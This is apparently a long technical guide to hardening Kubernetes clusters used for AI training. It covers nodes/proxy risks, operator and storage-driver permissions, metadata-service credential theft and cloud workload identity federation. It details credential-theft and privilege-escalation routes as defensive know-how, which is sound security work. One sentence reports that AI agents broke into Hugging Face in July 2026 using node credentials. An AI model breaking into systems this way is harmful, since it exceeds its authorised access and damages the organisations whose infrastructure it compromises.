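
Denis (2026) wrote in *nodes/proxy GET* that this leaves no trace in the audit logs. But Helton's own logs show that the API server records that a node checked whether the account had permission, though not the command or its target pod.

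Helton reported the behaviour to the Kubernetes Security Team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the team replied that the behaviour was intended and would not receive a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. The team agreed that `nodes/proxy` was a risk. But a fix would require both the kubelet and the API server to check two permissions for one request, which the team called "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred KEP-2862, a proposal that gives monitoring software narrower permissions for health checks, pod lists and similar data, so the software no longer needs `nodes/proxy`. The team expected KEP-2862 to become generally available in v1.36, and said it would then consider whether it could retire the old method.

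Helton objected that the project had just fixed the same mistake for `pods/exec` by adding the kind of second check it was now rejecting. The kubelet's code already assigns separate permissions to several other paths, and KEP-2862 leaves the behaviour unchanged for any account that still has `nodes/proxy`. Helton's comparison of two test requests is a weaker argument. The request through the API server failed and the one sent straight to the kubelet succeeded, but they also used different HTTP methods, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the route.

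The `pods/exec` fix is good evidence that nobody designed `get` to let users run commands. The team's reply is a better argument for choosing a different remedy than for the behaviour itself. Both positions imply that a permissions review can't treat `get` on `nodes/proxy` as read-only, and Kubernetes strengthened its documentation to say this two days after Helton published.

Helton found 69 Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes software) that mention the `nodes/proxy` permission, though some use it only with certain options. Administrators should check their monitoring software and replace `nodes/proxy` with the narrower permissions where the vendor supports them. Blocking network access to the kubelet's port, 10250, also stops the direct route, but Helton hadn't tested what else this might break. Network policies generally don't apply to pods that use host networking, as many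 training pods do, so those pods would need a different kind of block.

### Job operators, Ray and workflow engines

A Kubernetes operator is a program that watches for objects of a certain type, such as training jobs, and creates the pods they need. This section uses "operator" only for such programs and "administrator" for people. Anyone who takes over an operator's service account can create pods too, and can therefore use every other service account in the namespaces the operator covers.

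Many operators have permissions across the whole cluster. According to Ray's *Helm Chart RBAC*, the KubeRay operator gets a ClusterRole and a ClusterRoleBinding by default. Setting `singleNamespaceInstall` to `true` replaces them with a Role and a RoleBinding. Momento says its operator for the Valkey database has every permission on pods and secrets throughout the cluster because one copy manages databases in all namespaces. RBAC can't limit those permissions to the objects that the operator created.

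An intruder in a training pod may be able to make the KubeRay operator act for them, even without the operator's account. In a Ray job with autoscaling, the head pod needs permission to request more workers. Mixpeek, a software vendor that runs Ray on its customers' clusters, lists `get` and `patch` on the `rayclusters` object among the permissions of Ray's autoscaler. The autoscaler needs `patch` to change the number of workers, but RBAC can't restrict the verb to that field. The object also contains the template for worker pods, including their image and service account, so an intruder in the head pod could change the template and wait for KubeRay to create the pods. Administrators should treat `patch` on `rayclusters` as permission to create pods in that namespace. An admission rule on service accounts is a good safeguard.

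Researchers have found related problems in other operators. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-105312* (2026) describes a flaw in a management console for the messaging system Kafka. A tenant who could create the console's custom object could put any container image in it, which the operator would run. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) studied objects that refer to something in another namespace. A tenant who can't read a secret in another namespace can name it in their own object, and the operator, which has access to both namespaces, fetches it for them. The study found that more than 14% of operators were affected. In such cases the tenant's own RBAC permissions look modest, so a review that ignores what operators do with the tenant's objects will miss the route.

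Workflow engines, which run sequences of tasks such as data preparation, training and evaluation, can need even more access. *Kubernetes RBAC*, a documentation page for the engine Union, lists a component with all verbs on pods, secrets, service accounts, roles and cluster role bindings. The component creates namespaces and accounts for projects, so it needs much of this access, but anyone who steals its token can take over the cluster. Union gives the component that streams logs and events a separate account with read-only access, which limits the damage if an intruder compromises only that component.

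### Storage drivers on every node

A storage driver usually has a central controller and an agent on each node. The agent is the greater concern for a training cluster because it runs on the same machines as the training pods. If the agent shares the controller's service account, every GPU node holds a token with the controller's permissions.

Denis found a service account for Rook-Ceph, a Kubernetes storage system, that had the `nodes/proxy` permission and could read every secret in the cluster. Either permission would justify treating a node that holds the account's token as a route to the control plane.

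Researchers at Prisma Cloud analyzed popular Kubernetes platforms and found privileged credentials on every node in 62.5% of them. In half of the platforms, one container escape was enough to take over the whole cluster. These figures are from 2022, and Unit 42's follow-up article dates the analysis to before its own advice. Vendors have since changed their products, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is now.

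RBAC Atlas, a catalogue of permissions in open-source Kubernetes projects, has more recent counts. Its rule for permission to read secrets across the whole cluster matched 190 times. OpenEBS, another storage system, had the highest risk score of any project, with 90 findings rated critical. These are matches in installation files, so they don't show how many running clusters have the permissions.

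### Unit 42's study of operator privileges

Counting broad permissions doesn't show which ones an operator could do without. Yakim (2026) tried to measure this in *OperTraitors*, a Unit 42 study dated 29 September. The study used a tool called OperTraitor, which reads the RBAC rules of operators installed on a cluster or published in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model compares those rules with the functions described in each operator's documentation. The tool then scores the difference on a common risk scale, so that administrators can compare operators.

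Yakim found abandoned operators with excessive permissions still available in OperatorHub, and attributed many of the broad grants to developers who use wildcards to make installation smooth. One of the study's two cases led to CVE-2026-6389, a flaw in IBM's Turbonomic platform with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The affected agent collects application metrics, but IBM confirmed that the agent could read all secrets in the cluster without restriction, and that an attacker who compromised it might take over the cluster completely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6389* (2026) lists the affected versions as 8.16.0 up to but not including 8.18.0.

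The Turbonomic case supports the method, since the vendor accepted that the agent had more access than it should. The score is less certain. If the documentation leaves out a function, the model may judge a necessary permission to be excessive. An operator that needs to read every secret could also get a low score and still be just as useful to an intruder. Administrators can use the score to find permissions to remove, but they still need to rank accounts by what an intruder could reach with their permissions.

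### Rank service accounts by what they lead to

The review works best as a map of which accounts lead to which others:

1. List every service account with its permissions, including those from group bindings.
2. Draw a link from one account to another wherever the first can get the second's identity, whether by creating a pod, running a command, reading a secret, issuing a token or impersonating it. Count permission to change an operator's objects as pod creation if those objects contain a pod template.
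3. Follow the links from each account until they lead to no new ones.
4. Give the account the highest rank that it can reach.

| Rank | What the account leads to | Typical permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of the cluster | All verbs on all objects; `bind` or `escalate` on cluster roles; unrestricted impersonation; `nodes/proxy`; reading secrets, creating pods or issuing tokens throughout the cluster or in `kube-system` |
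| 2 | Other teams' jobs or checkpoints | Creating pods, running commands, issuing tokens or reading secrets in a namespace that several teams share |
| 3 | Other accounts in the same job | The same permissions in a namespace that contains only that job |
| 4 | No other account | Reading pods, jobs or queues |

Suppose `trainer` has the `edit` role in `pretrain`, as in the earlier table, and someone has installed a monitoring agent in the same namespace. The agent's account, `metrics`, has `get` on `nodes/proxy`. An intruder with the `trainer` token can create a pod that uses `metrics`, then run commands in other pods across the cluster. `trainer` therefore belongs in rank 1, even though its own roles don't let it change anything outside `pretrain`. Moving the agent to another namespace would close this route without changing the training job.

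Within each rank, the administrator should start with the accounts whose tokens are easiest to steal, which are those with tokens on GPU nodes and in pods that use downloaded packages, outside datasets or model-written code. A powerful account can wait if its only pod runs on a separate, well-guarded node.

### What tightening costs

Removing a permission takes effect at the next request, so a mistake can interrupt a training run immediately, but it can also go unnoticed for weeks. In an example from Mixpeek, KubeRay creates a new service account for each generation of a Ray cluster, so a role bound to the old account's name stops working after the first replacement. The only symptom is that Ray stops adding workers.

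GoLinuxCloud's *Operator RBAC Minimum Permissions* suggests narrowing a role by keeping only the permissions for calls that the audit log records for the account. The log must also cover rare events, so before relying on it, the administrator should run a test job that starts, adds workers, loses a pod, restarts from a checkpoint and shuts down. After the change, the same test should pass, and the audit log should show no unexpected refusals for that account.

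An administrator can't change the role in an existing binding, so they have to create a new binding and delete the old one. Creating the new binding first avoids an interruption. Because permissions add up, the account keeps the old access until the old binding is deleted. Upgrading a Helm chart may restore the broad role, so the administrator should compare permissions after every upgrade.

Confining an operator to certain namespaces means someone must add a binding whenever a team gets a new namespace. Running a separate copy of the operator for each team gives better isolation but means more copies to update. The administrator should leave Kubernetes' built-in system roles alone. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* advises against deleting them.

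An account may still be powerful after its permissions are carefully reduced. According to RBAC Atlas, the operator for AIStore, NVIDIA's storage system for AI data, once had a role that allowed all verbs on all objects. A later version lists specific permissions instead, but RBAC Atlas shows that it can still read secrets and create roles and role bindings. This is an improvement, but the operator's account would probably stay in rank 1.

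Unit 42 recommends using admission rules to restrict what accounts like this can do, or moving their privileged functions elsewhere. An administrator can keep an operator's pod off the GPU nodes at little cost by reserving a few ordinary machines for it. A storage agent has to run on every node that uses the storage, so it is better to move its powerful permissions to the central controller and give the agent a separate account.

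## Limiting node roles and access to the metadata service

An intruder in a training pod may have no useful RBAC permissions and still be able to get the node role's credentials from the instance metadata service. An administrator can block most pods from reaching the service, but this does not stop an intruder who has root on the node, because root can change anything on the machine. The damage then depends on what the node role permits and which other pods' tokens are on the node.

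### Why a node needs a cloud role

AWS's *Amazon EKS node IAM role* lists permissions for the machine lookups and image downloads mentioned earlier, and for the agent behind EKS Pod Identity, a newer way of giving each pod its own cloud role. The network plugin, which attaches network interfaces and assigns pod addresses, also uses the node role unless an administrator sets up a separate one. A storage driver that attaches disks may do the same. On GKE, nodes use their cloud identity for logging, monitoring and image downloads, according to Google Cloud's *Configure GKE node service accounts*.

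On EKS, a machine also uses the node role to join the cluster. The API server accepts AWS identities as logins and treats a caller with the node role as the node itself. An intruder who steals the role's credentials therefore gets an identity in the cluster as well as in the cloud account.

Datadog Security Labs' *Attacking and securing cloud identities in managed Kubernetes part 1* (2023) found that the standard policies on an EKS node role let an intruder download every container image in the account's registries, list its machines and clusters, and detach any network interface. In a training cluster, the images may contain unreleased code, and detaching interfaces could stop a training run. AWS now suggests a policy that covers only image downloads, and recommends moving the network permissions to a separate role for the network plugin.

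GKE nodes use the general-purpose Compute Engine default service account unless someone chooses another. Wiz found that this account had the Editor role, which would let an intruder read the project's secrets or delete its machines. Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata* warns that an attacker with a powerful node account could also use the cloud API to get into other machines directly. Google now offers a minimal role for nodes, and administrators can grant image access one repository at a time. On AKS, Wiz found that the node identity started with no roles, so any permissions it has were added later.

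### How extra permissions build up

Google Cloud's *Make IAM for GKE easier to use with Workload Identity Federation* explains that all workloads on a node share its credential, which can lead administrators to give it too many permissions. Suppose the jobs in `pretrain` need to read a dataset bucket. Giving each job its own cloud role takes some setup, while adding read access to the node role takes one change and works for every job. When a job later fails to load a checkpoint, someone adds access to the checkpoint bucket too. Both permissions then stay in place because nobody knows which jobs depend on them.

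If the node role can read the checkpoint bucket, an intruder can get the pre-training job's weights without compromising that job. They can instead compromise a researcher's notebook or a small evaluation job that runs on a node with that role and can reach the metadata service.

### How a pod gets the node role

The metadata service answers at 169.254.169.254, an address reachable only from the machine itself. A pod's requests leave through the node's network connection, so the service treats them as the node's own unless something blocks or redirects them. It returns temporary credentials for the node role. These credentials also work outside the cluster, and in Datadog's example they lasted a little over six hours.

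AWS's *Identity and Access Management* explains that setting up federation for a pod changes which credentials its software tries first but doesn't stop the pod from using the node's credentials.

The request to the metadata service doesn't pass through the API server, so the Kubernetes audit log doesn't record it. Later calls to the cloud provider appear under the node role. In Datadog's example, the caller's name included the machine's identifier, which would narrow an investigation to one node but wouldn't show which pod was responsible.

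One of two AWS settings that affect this route lets an administrator require programs to request a session token before reading anything from the metadata service. This stops most attacks in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an address, because the outsider usually can't make the application send the extra request. An intruder who already runs code in the pod can send it, as Datadog demonstrated.

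The hop limit keeps such an intruder out by restricting how many network steps the reply with the session token can travel. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs on the node's own network but expires before it gets to a pod with a separate network. *imds_http_hop_limit*, from the deployment platform Convox, points out that the limit has no effect if the service still accepts requests without a session token. Convox makes the token optional by default and sets the limit to 3. Administrators should therefore check the settings on their machines, since other software may have changed AWS's defaults.

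### Default protections on EKS, GKE and AKS

| | Amazon EKS | Google GKE | Azure AKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session token | Required by default on Amazon Linux 2023 | Not used | Not used |
| Hop limit | 1 or 2, depending on how the administrator creates the nodes | Not used | Not used |
| Metadata proxy | None | Always on in Autopilot; optional in Standard | None |
| Can an ordinary pod get the node's credentials by default? | No if the hop limit is 1; yes if it is 2 | No where the proxy runs; otherwise yes | Yes |
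| Can a pod with host networking get them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On EKS, the default hop limit is 1 for managed node groups without a launch template (a saved set of machine settings) and 2 for those with a custom machine image in their template, according to AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023*. A training cluster may well use a custom image, for instance to install particular GPU drivers, and so get the weaker setting. In EKS Auto Mode, where AWS manages the machines, the limit is 1 and administrators can't change it. The supported machines listed in AWS's *Learn about Amazon EKS Auto Mode Managed instances* include several types used for training, such as the p5 and p6 families.

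AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) called a hop limit of 1 incompatible with containers that have their own network, because they couldn't reach the metadata service. Blocking that access is now the reason for choosing a limit of 1.

Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a proxy, the GKE metadata server, that runs on every node and intercepts requests to the metadata address. The proxy uses federation to give the calling pod its own cloud identity instead of the node's. In Standard clusters, administrators have to enable this for the cluster and its node pools. An older option, metadata concealment, hid the kubelet's credentials but not those of the node's service account, and Google recommends replacing it.

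The proxy can also cause failures. It takes a few seconds to accept requests from a new pod, so a job that accesses its storage bucket as soon as it starts needs to retry. A large cluster that gives every workload a separate service account can have more than 3,000 of them, and the proxy may then use so much memory that the kubelet terminates it.

AKS lets all pods reach the metadata service by default. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes an optional block. As of May 2026, it was still in preview and Microsoft didn't recommend it for production. The block doesn't work with several add-ons, including Azure Machine Learning, Azure Policy and Azure's container monitoring, and trying to enable it on a cluster that has them produces an error. Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service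 (AKS)* describes an alternative, which is to block the metadata service's address with a network policy in every user namespace.

### The gap for pods with host networking

Pods with host networking, such as Microsoft AI's training pods, can get the node's credentials on all three services, because the metadata service can't distinguish them from the node. A cluster can therefore pass a check for hop limits or network policies while its training pods still have full access to the node role.

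A narrower defence on Linux is a firewall rule on the node that matches the user ID of the process sending a request, which can block a training container that runs as its own non-root user. Azure has a more complete version of this idea for virtual machines, the Metadata Security Protocol. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) describes an agent on the machine that checks which process sent each request and allows only requests from processes on an approved list. The announcement doesn't specify whether AKS nodes support it.

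On GKE, newer versions of the driver that mounts storage buckets let host-network pods authenticate with their own service accounts. A training job can then read its data without using the node's permissions. The pod can still request the node's credentials, but the administrator no longer needs to give those credentials access to storage.

### What changes when the intruder has root on the node

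Blocking the metadata address keeps the node role from an intruder who can only send requests from a pod with its own network. An intruder with root can send the request from the node's network instead, or remove the block. Microsoft warns that someone with a shell on the node can change the firewall rules behind its AKS restriction, and that the rules come back only when the node restarts or is reimaged.

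The role's permissions are then the only limit on what an attacker can do in the cloud account. Since nodes in a group usually share one role, root on any of them gives the same cloud access. An administrator can reduce that access by giving GPU nodes a separate role, without the permissions that controllers on other machines need. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also used node credentials.

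### What a node's identity can do in the cluster

Each kubelet has its own Kubernetes identity, such as `system:node:gpu-node-118`, and belongs to the group `system:nodes`. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes two controls that the API server uses to restrict kubelets. The node authorizer lets a kubelet read secrets only if pods on its node use them. It also limits the kubelet to reading its own node object and the pods on that node, a restriction that became stable in v1.34. NodeRestriction, an admission rule, lets the kubelet modify only that node object and those pods.

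These controls also stop an attacker with a stolen node identity from creating a pod under a powerful service account. The original design, *kubelet authorizer*, allows a node to create only mirror pods, which are the API server's records of pods that the kubelet started from local files. Mirror pods can't refer to secrets or service accounts.

The node authorizer and NodeRestriction both identify a kubelet by its name and group. If a cluster gives its kubelets credentials in another form, neither control applies, and the kubelets have whatever permissions they were granted by other means. If a cluster runs the node authorizer without NodeRestriction, a kubelet can change other nodes and the pods on them.

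The kubelet still has to fetch tokens for the pods on its node, and anyone with its identity can do the same. In a test on EKS, Datadog took the node role's credentials from the metadata service, logged in to the cluster as the node and requested a token for another pod on the same machine. That pod's service account had every permission in the test cluster. This attack doesn't require root, so on EKS blocking access to the metadata service protects the cluster as well as the cloud account. The limit on token audiences introduced in Kubernetes v1.33 doesn't help if the other pod already has a token for the API server.

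An intruder with root doesn't even have to request the tokens, because the kubelet has already written them to files on the node.

### Why infrastructure pods remain exposed

When a training pod has a node to itself, most of the other tokens on that node belong to infrastructure components. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* lists storage drivers, the network plugin and kube-proxy, which routes traffic to services, as common examples. Each component uses the same service account on every node, so AWS advises administrators to treat the RBAC and cloud permissions of these accounts as accessible from every node. Storage drivers can have especially powerful permissions, for the reasons given in the previous section.

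Moving permissions off the node role only partly protects them. If the network plugin gets its own cloud role, a training pod that reaches the metadata service can no longer detach network interfaces. But the plugin's token is on the same node, so an intruder with root can use it to get the same permissions. The change is still worth making, because taking over a node is much harder than sending a web request from a pod. If a permission is too dangerous to expose to an intruder who has taken over the node, the administrator has to move the program that needs it to another machine.

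### SPIFFE and SPIRE have the same limit

Some organisations use a separate system for workload identity, such as SPIRE, the reference implementation of the open standard SPIFFE. A SPIRE agent on each node works out which workload a process belongs to and gives the process a short-lived identity document that other services can verify. These documents are meant to replace long-lived secrets, and workloads show them to each other instead of service account tokens.

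In *The Machine With Many Faces*, a Unit 42 study published on 10 September, Garzi (2026) tested what an intruder with root on the node could do. The agent that issues identity documents to workloads identifies a process by looking at its control group, the label Linux uses to group a container's processes. An intruder with root can falsify this information, and in the study the agent then issued another workload's identity document to a process the attacker controlled. Unit 42 had not seen the technique used in a real attack.

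The attack shows a limit on what SPIRE can protect, since it starts only after the intruder has taken over the node. The SPIRE agent, like the kubelet, has to rely on the node's operating system for its information. As with service account tokens, a short lifetime for SPIRE credentials presumably helps only once the intruder loses access. Garzi advises assuming that root on a node gives access to every identity available there. Operators who move from service account tokens to SPIRE therefore still need to decide which workloads may share a node.

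### The order of fixes and how to test them

Removing storage access from the node role should come first, because it helps against every intruder described here, including one with root. The administrator can search the cloud provider's access log for storage requests made under the node role, identify the jobs that made them by checking which pods were on those nodes at the time, and give each job its own cloud role. Removing the permission before every job has its own role will make the remaining jobs fail when they next read data or save a checkpoint.

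To test the change, the administrator can try to list the checkpoint bucket from a node, using the node's own credentials. The storage service should refuse the request. A new node should still be able to join the cluster and download an image it has never had, and a training job should still be able to save a checkpoint and restart from it.

The next fix is to block the metadata address for ordinary pods. On EKS, this means requiring session tokens and setting the hop limit to 1 in every node group's launch template. AWS advises against turning the metadata service off because some software on the node, such as the program that prepares nodes for shutdown, needs it. On GKE, the administrator should enable the metadata proxy on all node pools. On AKS, the administrator can use either Microsoft's block, which takes effect only after the nodes get a fresh image, or network policies. Standard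 network policies have no deny rules, so a second policy that allows all outbound traffic would reopen the address. Network policies also work only if the cluster's network plugin enforces them.

Microsoft's test for AKS, which also works for EKS, sends the same request to the metadata address from two pods. The request from an ordinary pod should time out after about ten seconds. The request from a pod with host networking should succeed, which confirms that the service is running and that the block caused the timeout. On GKE the proxy also responds to ordinary pods, so the administrator should check that the account named in the reply isn't the node's. The test should cover every node group, because one with a custom image can have different settings. For EKS, Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends Datadog's Managed Kubernetes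 Auditing Toolkit, which checks whether the block works.

After that, the administrator should list all pods with `hostNetwork: true` and decide which ones need it. An admission rule can then reject the setting everywhere else. The administrator can test the rule by submitting a pod with host networking in a namespace that forbids it, which should be refused. Jobs that lose host networking may communicate more slowly, so it is sensible to test them in a short run at full scale before starting a long one.

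The fourth fix is to make sure that the node authorizer and NodeRestriction are both active. The administrator can check the authorizer by impersonating a node and asking about a secret that no pod on the node uses:

```
kubectl auth can-i get secret/eval-key --namespace evals \
  --as system:node:gpu-node-118 --as-group system:nodes
```

The answer should be "no". To test NodeRestriction, the administrator can impersonate the same node and try to add a label to a different node, using the server's dry-run mode so that nothing changes. The API server should reject the request.

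The infrastructure accounts take the longest, because their permissions often come from vendors. The administrator should list every service account with a pod on a GPU node, along with its RBAC permissions and any cloud role. On EKS, for example, a setting in the disk driver's Helm chart revokes the driver's permission to modify nodes, but this also disables a feature that removes taints, which keep pods off a node. Afterward, no listed account should be in rank 1 of the earlier ranking or have a cloud role that can read another team's checkpoints. On clusters that use SPIRE, the administrator should also run Spooffe, a Unit 42 tool that shows which workloads' identities someone with root on a given node could obtain.

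## Setting up and checking federation to cloud roles

Once an administrator removes storage access from the node role, each training job needs another way to reach its checkpoints. With workload identity federation, the job exchanges a Kubernetes token for cloud credentials that expire within a day. A review of the cluster's RBAC roles will miss any errors in the rules for this exchange, because those rules are in the cloud account.

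### How the exchange works

The exchange usually follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service accept identities from another.

1. The cluster publishes its public signing keys on the web, under the issuer address that appears in its tokens. On EKS, Datadog Security Labs found that anyone can read them. This is safe because a public key can verify a signature but not create one.
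2. An administrator registers the issuer with the cloud provider and writes a rule that links a service account to a cloud role.
3. The pod receives an extra service account token whose audience is the cloud provider. On EKS the audience is `sts.amazonaws.com`, for example.
4. The cloud provider's library, running in the pod, sends this token to the provider.
5. The provider checks the signature and expiry time, then compares the token's issuer, subject and audience with the administrator's rule.
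6. If everything matches, the provider returns short-lived cloud credentials.

A service that checks tokens only against public keys can't detect that a pod has been deleted, so an intruder can keep exchanging the pod's token until it expires.

Federation also makes the cluster's private signing key more valuable, because anyone who has it could sign a valid token for any service account in the cluster and so get any cloud role linked to one. On EKS, AWS holds this key. On a self-managed cluster, the key is on the control plane machines and needs as much protection as the most powerful of those roles.

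### IAM Roles for Service Accounts

IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA) dates from 2019 and is the older of two federation systems on AWS. Identity and Access Management (IAM) is the AWS service that manages roles. Each role has a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do, and a trust policy, which lists who can use it. The trust policy below follows the format in AWS's *Assign IAM roles to Kubernetes service accounts* and lets only the `trainer` service account in the `pretrain` namespace use the role.

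```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "TrainerInPretrainOnly",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:oidc-provider/oidc.example.com/id/A"
    },
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "oidc.example.com/id/A:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
        "oidc.example.com/id/A:sub": "system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer"
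      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The administrator also annotates the service account with the role's name. A webhook in the cluster then gives new pods under that account the extra token and configures their software to request that role. Datadog notes that the webhook is only a convenience, since anyone creating a pod could add the same settings by hand. Removing the annotation therefore doesn't revoke access, but changing the trust policy prevents new exchanges.

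The extra token lasts 24 hours by default. An annotation can shorten this to an hour, as Johnson (2025) shows in *Securing Cloud Access with Kubernetes Workload Identity*. The caller chooses how long the cloud credentials last. According to a copy of AWS's documentation on MetaCPAN, they last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the role's own limit allows it.

A copied token works outside the cluster. Datadog took a token and the role's name, which was in the environment variables, from a test pod and exchanged the token for AWS credentials. Datadog also used the node credentials stolen in its earlier test to request another pod's token with the AWS audience, and got that pod's cloud role.

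CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, records the exchange. Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024) shows that the entry includes the namespace, service account and issuer, but not the pod's name. The entry also includes the new access key's identifier, which appears again in the entry for each later call made with that key, so an investigator can trace a download from the bucket to the service account.

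### EKS Pod Identity

AWS introduced EKS Pod Identity in November 2023 and now recommends it where possible. An administrator links a service account to a role by creating an association through the EKS API. The role's trust policy names an AWS service, `pods.eks.amazonaws.com`, rather than a particular cluster's issuer.

An agent on each node handles the exchange. The pod's software sends the agent a 24-hour token, and the agent forwards it to AWS. According to *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2023), the agent authorises this request with the node role's credentials. AWS's *AssumeRoleForPodIdentity* confirms that AWS refuses the request if the caller lacks permission.

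A copied token is therefore not enough outside the cluster, where the intruder also needs node credentials or another AWS identity with the right permission. Datadog's guide to attacking EKS says that token theft works under both AWS systems, but for Pod Identity this appears to be true only if the intruder can reach the agent or make the authorised request. An intruder in the pod can reach the agent and copy the cloud credentials it returns, which do work outside the cluster.

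The agent caches credentials for six hours, according to AWS (2025), and changing an association doesn't clear the cache. An administrator who narrows a job's access this way should replace its pods so that they get new credentials.

Pod Identity makes investigations easier because the CloudTrail entry also includes the cluster and the pod's name. It also makes reviews easier because the administrator can list the associations, whereas with IRSA they have to find every role that accepts the cluster's issuer, read its conditions and work out which pods match.

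Two details can cause trouble during a move from IRSA to Pod Identity:

- AWS's software looks for credentials in a fixed order and checks for IRSA first. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* presents this as a way to migrate safely, since the job continues to use its old role until someone removes the old settings. But if nobody removes them, the new and perhaps narrower role has no effect.
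- The agent uses the address 169.254.170.23, while the metadata service uses 169.254.169.254. A network policy that blocks the whole 169.254 range will stop pods from getting their own cloud roles.

### Workload Identity Federation for GKE

On GKE, the administrator grants permissions directly to a Kubernetes service account. When someone enables federation, GKE creates an identity pool for the Google Cloud project. In that pool, each service account in the project's clusters has a name made up of its namespace and account name, and the administrator can grant that name access to a bucket.

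When a pod asks for credentials, the metadata proxy described earlier gets a token for the pod from the API server and exchanges it with Google for an access token. The access token lasts an hour by default. Google Cloud notes that the proxy caches access tokens, so a pod may receive one with less time left.

The pod doesn't need to hold the token used in this exchange. According to Johnson, the ordinary token in a GKE pod has the cluster's own address as its audience and a lifetime of one year. Because of that audience, a copy probably can't be exchanged for cloud credentials. An intruder in the pod can instead request an access token from the proxy and use it elsewhere until it expires.

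Google Cloud's *Reduce identity sameness risks in multi-tenant fleets* explains that access tokens include the caller's identifier. For a service account, the identifier consists of the project's pool, the namespace and the account name. Log entries based on this identifier would identify the account but not the pod. If several clusters share the project, the entries might not identify the cluster either.

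### Microsoft Entra Workload ID

On AKS, a pod usually gets access to Azure through a managed identity, which is an Azure identity that software can use without storing a password. The administrator adds a federated identity credential to the managed identity. This credential is a rule with one issuer, one subject and one audience. Microsoft doesn't support wildcards in any of these fields, so a misplaced wildcard can't make the rule too broad.

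A webhook adds the extra token to pods labeled `azure.workload.identity/use: "true"`. By default, it adds the token to every container in the pod, including helpers such as log collectors, but an annotation can exclude containers that don't need it.

Microsoft gives the Kubernetes token a default lifetime of one hour and allows up to 24. The Entra token that the pod receives in exchange expires after 24 hours regardless, so shortening the Kubernetes token's lifetime has a limited effect.

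A copied token should work outside the cluster, because the pod normally sends it to a public Microsoft address. Johnson also describes how to let pods on EKS and GKE sign in to Azure the same way, so the caller doesn't have to be in Azure. Entra's sign-in logs record the managed identity, so if several jobs share it, the administrator may need other evidence to tell them apart.

A managed identity can have at most 20 federated credentials. Microsoft's *Identity bindings for Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) (Preview)* describes a feature that avoids this limit. With identity bindings, each managed identity needs only one federated credential, and RBAC rules in each cluster determine which service accounts can use the identity. This makes large installations easier to manage, but it also means someone who can change cluster role bindings may be able to give a new workload access to Azure. The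 feature is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production use.

### The four systems compared

| | IRSA | EKS Pod Identity | Federation for GKE | Entra Workload ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the administrator configures trust | The role's trust policy | An association in EKS, plus the role's trust policy | Permissions on the bucket or project | A federated credential on the managed identity |
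| Lifetime of the Kubernetes token | 24 hours by default | 24 hours | The pod doesn't hold the exchange token | 1 hour by default, up to 24 |
| Lifetime of the cloud credentials | 1 hour by default, up to 12 | 6 hours, or 59 minutes when a role in another account is involved | 1 hour by default | 24 hours |
| Does a copied Kubernetes token work outside the cluster? | Yes | Only with an AWS identity that may make the exchange | Probably not, if it is the pod's ordinary token | Yes |
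| Do copied cloud credentials work outside? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the cloud log identifies | Namespace, service account and issuer | Cluster, namespace, service account and pod | Probably project, namespace and service account | The managed identity |

For IRSA and Entra, an intruder can exchange a copied token for cloud credentials just before the token expires, so the lifetimes of the token and the credentials add up. If an intruder copies an IRSA token as soon as the pod receives it, then loses access to the pod, the token works for 24 hours and the last credentials obtained with it can work for another 12, for a total of 36. If the administrator limits both lifetimes to an hour, the total is two hours. For Entra, the default total is 25 hours.

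These limits matter less if the intruder only wants one copy of the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes, which an intruder could download in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

### Missing subject and audience conditions

An IRSA trust policy without a subject condition admits every service account in the cluster. This can happen by accident when software writes the policy. Gruntwork's *EKS IAM Role Assume Role Policy for Kubernetes Service Accounts* documents a module for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. The module has separate inputs for namespaces and service accounts, and if both are null, it allows every service account in every namespace. The training job will still work, so people may not notice the missing condition.

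The audience condition is easier to forget because a policy can look specific without it. Johnson's example policy for EKS checks the subject but not the audience. AWS still checks the token's audience against the list that the administrator registered for the issuer. But if that list contains a second audience, the role will also accept tokens meant for that recipient. The recipient, or someone who compromises it, could then use the pod's token to assume the pod's cloud role.

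The standard trust policy in AWS's *Create IAM role with trust policy required by EKS Pod Identity* (2026) does not restrict the role to a namespace or service account, so anyone in the AWS account who can create associations and assign the role could link it to a service account they control. Administrators can prevent this by adding conditions on the cluster, namespace and service account tags that EKS attaches to each exchange.

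### What a wildcard admits

Suppose a cluster has 40 namespaces with five service accounts each, and every namespace has an account called `trainer`. An administrator wants to let the `trainer` account in `pretrain` write checkpoints. The table shows how many identities each subject condition would admit.

| Subject condition | Calculation | Identities admitted |
|---|---|---|
| `system:serviceaccount:*:*` | 40 × 5 | 200 |
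| `system:serviceaccount:*:trainer` | 40 × 1 | 40 |
| `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:*` | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer` | 1 × 1 | 1 |

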